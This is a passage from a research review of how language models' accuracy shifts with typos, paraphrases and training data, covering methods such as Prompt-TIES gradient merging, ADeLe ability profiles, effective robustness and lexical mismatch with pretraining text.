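Spell-checking did little to help Llama 3.1 8B when Zhu and colleagues tested it on 100 items each from GSM8K and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. After keyboard noise, spell-checking added three correct answers on BoolQ and two on GSM8K. After swaps, it reduced the number of correct answers by one on BoolQ and four on GSM8K. All of these differences could be chance. A spell-checker can pick the wrong word, and it has no basis for flagging a wrong number.

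Letting a model rewrite the prompt is riskier. When Llama 3.1 8B rewrote prompts containing keyboard noise, it answered eight more GSM8K questions correctly, but its accuracy on BoolQ fell from 73% to 13% because it altered the passages the questions were about. Rewrites by the larger Llama 3.3 70B recovered all the accuracy lost to keyboard noise on BoolQ and made no difference in the other three conditions. A stronger model would probably repair words better, but only the user knows what a mistyped number should have been.

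Another approach is to ask the same question in several phrasings and take the most common answer. Suppose each phrasing independently has an 80% chance of getting the right answer. A majority vote over five phrasings is then right 94% of the time, but if the chance is only 20%, the vote is right just 6% of the time. Voting makes answers steadier without necessarily making more of them right. This is consistent with Faghih and colleagues' finding that a majority vote barely changed GPT-4.1's score on SimpleQA.

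In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, Sadrieh notes that combining answers multiplies the number of calls to the model. At the token counts in the earlier cost estimate, one phrasing costs 1.6 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra and five cost 8 cents. The extra cost is trivial for one important question but large for a service that answers millions.

### Training on many phrasings

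Sadrieh's own experiments build stability into the model during training. The usual method is to train on several phrasings of each instruction. Each phrasing produces a gradient, here meaning the direction and size of the change to each parameter. Ordinary training averages these gradients, even when they point in opposite directions.

In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two of the five phrasings produced gradients in opposite directions for 57% of parameters, and averaging reduced the gradients' size by about a fifth. The 57% is well below the 94% expected if the directions were random.

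Sadrieh's Prompt-TIES method merges the gradients from different phrasings by first dropping the smallest 20% of changes from each. For each parameter, it then picks the direction with the larger total and averages only the changes in that direction. If three phrasings produce changes of +3, +2 and −1, a plain average gives +1.33, while Prompt-TIES gives +2.5. A variant called Prompt-DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

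Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, whose task types were not in the training data. The main measure of stability was the variance of an item's score across phrasings, averaged over items that the model could solve under at least one phrasing. Both merging methods nearly halved this variance in Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, with little loss of accuracy.

They had no such advantage in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Sadrieh trained these two with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, and considers LoRA the likely cause. Model size could also be the cause, since Sadrieh used LoRA only on the two large models and fully trained the two small ones.

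A simpler method, shuffling all the phrasings together in the training data, gave the highest average accuracy of the arrangements tested in three of the four models. It raised their scores by 1.4 to 2.6 points over training on a single phrasing, but it didn't reliably reduce the variance.

Accuracy and stability need different methods because a model can become consistently wrong, which lowers the variance without raising the average score. Sadrieh saw signs of this in six especially unstable questions. After Prompt-TIES, Llama 3.2 1B answered four of them the same way under every phrasing, but at least one of those answers was wrong. Sadrieh's explanation is that varied phrasings help a model generalise, while merging reduces the conflict between phrasings of the same example.

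Using one good phrasing for every item wouldn't solve the problem, because on average 54% of the gap between an item's best and worst phrasings came from phrasings that suited some items and not others. Two methods that reward a model for treating phrasings alike were unreliable on new tasks. Stability may be easier when the task is fixed. *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (2025) reports that training on varied prompts made models much steadier at the narrow task of labelling table columns.

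Sadrieh didn't test typos. To reduce their effect, Zhu and colleagues recommend changing how models learn to process words. One existing technique splits words randomly during training, so that a model doesn't depend on a single set of tokens for each word. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether this technique protects against typos.

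## Can we predict where a model will succeed, and does its training data explain it?

Users need to know how reliable a model is at their task, but average scores are a poor guide because models' capabilities are uneven. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a simple mathematical account of this problem.

Gans places all possible tasks along a line. The model knows the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers between them, so it does worse in wide gaps. At position x in a gap that runs from a to b, its expected squared error is

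(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

This is 0.5 in the middle of a gap of length 2, and 2 in the middle of a gap of length 8. If gaps of these two lengths alternate, the average gap has length 5, but 80% of tasks fall in the long gaps. The average task is therefore in a gap of length 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8. Doubling the number of known points cuts the lengths to 1 and 4, but 80% of tasks still fall in the longer gaps, so on this account a model can keep improving and stay just as uneven.

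Real tasks don't lie on a line, and the theory doesn't show where a particular model's gaps are. Lexin Zhou and other researchers showed in *Nature* in 2024 that the models of that time lacked even a range of easy tasks on which they were fully reliable.

### Predicting success from a task's demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, a method for predicting whether a model will get a particular item right. *Nature* published the study on April 1, 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

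ADeLe rates every item on 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover mental skills such as logical reasoning, and five cover knowledge of fields such as natural science. The other two are volume and atypicality, which reflect how long a competent person would need and how unusual the item is. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks using written descriptions of each level. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus ratings of five people.

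The team then ran 15 models on the items, from OpenAI's early Babbage to its reasoning model o1. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. They estimated this using only items on which no other demand is higher, so that a failure probably comes from the scale in question. For example, Llama 3.1 405B's ability in natural-science knowledge is 4.3, so it should get about half of the items at that level right, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

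The 18 abilities together make up the model's ability profile. Zhou and colleagues illustrate how to use a profile with only four scales:

| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 | Scale 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Item's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ability minus demand | 1 | −2 | 3 | 2 |

The model's ability exceeds the item's demands on three scales but falls two levels short on scale 2, so it will probably fail. An item with demands (0, 1, 3, 1) has the same total demand but is within the model's ability on every scale. Two items can therefore look equally hard to a person while the model solves only one of them.

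To make its forecasts, the team trained a separate predictor for each model. The predictor combines many decision trees to estimate the probability of a right answer from an item's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

The table shows how well these predictors separate successes from failures. Each figure is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to a random item the model got right than to a random item it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The averages give more weight to more accurate models. The last column is for an alternative predictor, a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on the text of the questions.

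| Items come from | GPT-4o | o1 | Average, 15 models | Rival predictor, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

These figures come from the 2025 preprint. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the *Nature* version, reports about 88% accuracy on unfamiliar tasks for models like GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. If 88% is the share of correct predictions, it is well above the 71% that always predicting success would achieve for GPT-4o in the preprint. But 88% may instead be the measure used in the table, where GPT-4o also scores 0.88, though on familiar tasks.

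The drop in prediction accuracy for o1 on new benchmarks is a concern, because the strongest models of 2026 also reason before they answer. Zhou and colleagues partly attribute the weaker predictions to a shortage of very hard items. Even at level 5, the best models they tested succeeded fairly often. Predicting the performance of today's models would require harder items and longer scales.

Only the atypicality scale bears on training data. It rates how uncommon a task is and how unlikely the item is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in tests. The rating is only a rough proxy for how unlike the training data an item is, because GPT-4o judges the item from its text without searching any training data. Atypical items also tended to be more demanding on other scales, so a model may fail on them because they are hard rather than unfamiliar.

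### Predicting success is not predicting stability

ADeLe predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly, but not whether it will still be correct after a user rewords the question. A good paraphrase leaves the question's demands almost unchanged, so ADeLe predicts almost the same probability of success for every wording.

Suppose a predictor gives the model a 50% chance of success on each of ten items. The model might get the same five right and the same five wrong under every wording, for a brittleness score of 0. Or it might get all ten right under half of the wordings, for a brittleness score of 1. The prediction is equally good in both cases. To predict stability, researchers would have to run the rated items in several wordings and train a predictor on how much the results vary.

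They would also have to do this separately for each kind of change. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered 100 school arithmetic problems in several ways, at up to five levels of severity. Golsefid defines a model's "collapse" as the mildest level where its accuracy falls below 80% of its original score.

None of the four models collapsed under paraphrasing. Phi-4 mini, the weakest, collapsed at the second level of typos but withstood irrelevant sentences and extra background at every level. GPT-4o mini withstood typos but collapsed at the first level of irrelevant sentences and the third level of extra background. The two strongest, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, withstood all of these changes. A single robustness score for each model would hide the fact that Phi-4 mini and GPT-4o mini collapse under different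 changes.

Asking a model to forecast its own success takes less work than building a predictor, but the forecasts are too optimistic. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off. Most were still better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. In another experiment, the models received a series of tasks and could solve about half of them. Even after seeing their own failures, they expected to solve more than half of the rest.

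### How researchers separate robustness from accuracy

OpenAI also asks how robustness relates to training data. Before researchers could answer that for image models, they needed a better way to measure robustness. Models that recognise familiar kinds of photo better usually recognise unfamiliar kinds better too, so a high score on unfamiliar photos doesn't show that a model is unusually robust.

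In 2020, Taori and colleagues proposed a correction called effective robustness. Researchers plot many ordinary models' accuracy on a standard test against their accuracy on a shifted one, and fit a curve, β. Then

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on the standard test)

Ordinary models typically lost 12 percentage points of accuracy between ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photos, and ImageNetV2, a newer set collected in a similar way. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images, lost only 6. If CLIP and an ordinary model both score 75% on ImageNet, but CLIP scores 69% on ImageNetV2 and the ordinary model scores 63%, the 6-point difference is CLIP's effective robustness.

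Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, found that this advantage came mainly from the more diverse mix of images. They trained some models with captions and others with plain labels on the same 463,622 photos, and the captions alone gave no extra robustness. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images as the cause, because training on random subsets changed accuracy but not effective robustness.

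The same correction would be useful for typos, since a model that scores well on misspelled prompts may simply be good at the task.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, looked for a similar pattern in language models. They compared each model's loss on general web text with its loss on test questions. Loss is low when a model gives high probability to the correct text. Using more than 6,000 saved stages of training, they found that the two losses followed a smooth curve:

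test loss ≈ K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach on each kind of text, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially more than changing the tokenizer or the architecture, which moved it only a little. Even replacing Llama with the very different Mamba had only a small effect. Model size had almost no effect on the curve, although larger models usually sit further along it.

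This is controlled evidence that training data shapes how learning carries over from one kind of text to another, but it doesn't show that data makes a model robust to rewording. Loss can also improve without any visible gain in ability. One Mamba model's loss on a school science test followed the curve, but its accuracy never rose above chance. The tokenizer had little effect on clean text, but typos do harm partly by splitting words into unfamiliar pieces.

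### Do models do better on familiar tasks and words?

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) linked several weaknesses of earlier language models to their training to predict the next word. One of its tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common on the web and a shift of 12 is rare, but the two are equally simple. If a model decodes one much better than the other, a likely reason is that it saw that shift more often in training.

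*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether o1 had the same weaknesses. o1 did far better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the task or the example was probable. The study varied the prompts and not the training data, so its results are consistent with the idea that training data explains the pattern, but they don't prove it.

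Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, did vary the data. They trained models from scratch on four collections of web text, then measured how well the words in each collection matched those in ten tests. If Q(w) is a word's share of the test and P(w) is its share of the training text, the mismatch is

−Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Suppose a test used only two words, equally often. If each made up 1/1,024 of the training text, the mismatch would be 10 bits. If one made up 1/512 and the other 1/8,192, it would be 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 13 = 11 bits. The mismatch is therefore higher when some of the test's words are very rare in the training text.

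On every test, models scored higher when their training text matched the test better. No collection of training text was best on every test. Among the largest models, which had up to 3.36 billion parameters, those trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages, scored highest on school science, while those trained on C4, an older and more general collection, scored highest on two tests of everyday common sense. Uneven training data may therefore be one source of uneven capabilities. But the collections differ in much more than their vocabulary, so this part of the study shows only a correlation.

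A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Kim and colleagues took a single collection and kept the 20% of documents whose words best matched seven of the tests. They trained new models on either these documents or a random selection, using the same amount of text. For a 1.34-billion-parameter model trained on documents from FineWeb-Edu, using the matched documents instead of the random ones raised accuracy on the seven tests from 59.1% to 61.9%. Accuracy on four other tests rose from 42.6% to 43.4%, a difference small enough to be chance.

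Leaked test questions don't explain most of the benefit. With another collection, DCLM, the gain on the seven tests was 4.1 points, and it was still 3.4 points after the team removed documents that overlapped with the tests. So choosing different documents does change where a model succeeds. Whether the words themselves cause the change is less clear, because a document full of words from science questions probably also teaches science. The word measure also failed to rank the collections correctly on tests of arithmetic, grammar and languages other than English. Kim and colleagues leave paraphrased questions to future work.

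Rare words do less harm than this might suggest. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) gave models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. Some pairs used words that appear roughly 3,000 to 300,000 times per billion words of English, and others used words that appear roughly 16 to 160 times per billion.

All the models assigned much lower probability to sentences with rare words, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 2.6 points for Gemma 4 31B, with five other models in between. The losses were concentrated where the answer depends on how a particular word is used. For example, a model should prefer "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" to the same sentence with "lolled", because a person can lug something but can't loll it. The models matched "these" with a plural noun as well as before.

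Unfamiliar wording alone is therefore not enough to cause a failure. It seems to matter most when the model lacks knowledge that the answer requires. This may be why paraphrases in ordinary words usually barely change average accuracy.

### How near-perfect averages can hide failures

Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, trained small networks on an artificial game, for which it is possible to calculate every right answer. In each round, the network sees a board that counts as low, neutral or high, depending on a sum. A high board switches a hidden mode on, a low board switches it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. The network has to give the probabilities for the next board:

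| Mode | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| On | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In ordinary games, three networks had average errors of 0.0003 bits or less, compared with 0.0135 bits for a predictor that knows the current board but not the earlier ones. Tsiokos then constructed sequences in which up to eight neutral boards follow a high or low one, so the network has to keep track of the mode. In the worst cases, the network put about 0.25 of the probability in the wrong place. This equals the difference between the two rows of the table, so the network was as wrong as if it had mistaken one mode for the other. Eight neutral boards in a row have a probability of 1 in 65,536, so failures on such sequences hardly affect the average.

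The networks also misread some individual boards, and these errors were fairly predictable. In a later version of the experiment, 433 of the 473 misread boards had sums close to a boundary between categories, compared with only 4% of all boards. But finding this pattern required knowing the game's rule, and nobody has such a rule for most of what people ask a language model.

Gaps in the training data don't fully explain these failures. Tsiokos gave networks the exact sums and the same training data, and changed only the format of the sums. Three networks with a separate input for each possible sum misread 0, 0 and 2 boards, while three that received the sums as ordinary numbers misread 317, 121 and 10. These networks had only about 40,000 parameters and played one game, so whether large language models fail for similar reasons is an open question.

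### What undisclosed training data prevents

The companies behind the strongest models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't count how often a phrasing or misspelling appeared in GPT-6.2 Astra's training data, check whether that data contained a test's questions, or calculate Kim and colleagues' measure of mismatch. They have to use substitutes, such as the general word frequencies in FreqBLiMP or GPT-4o's ratings of atypicality. If a substitute fails to predict where a model is robust, it may be a poor measure of the training data, or the training data may not explain the model's robustness.

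Access to the training data alone would still not show cause and effect, because rare phrasings may also be harder to understand. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on text with different amounts of misspelling or paraphrasing, then compare how much their answers change with the wording. Outsiders can do this only with models far smaller than the commercial ones.

Sadrieh's experiments come close to such a test, although they varied the phrasing only in later training. A shuffled mix of phrasings improved accuracy more reliably than it improved stability, so the data that helps a model succeed more often may not be the data that makes it robust.
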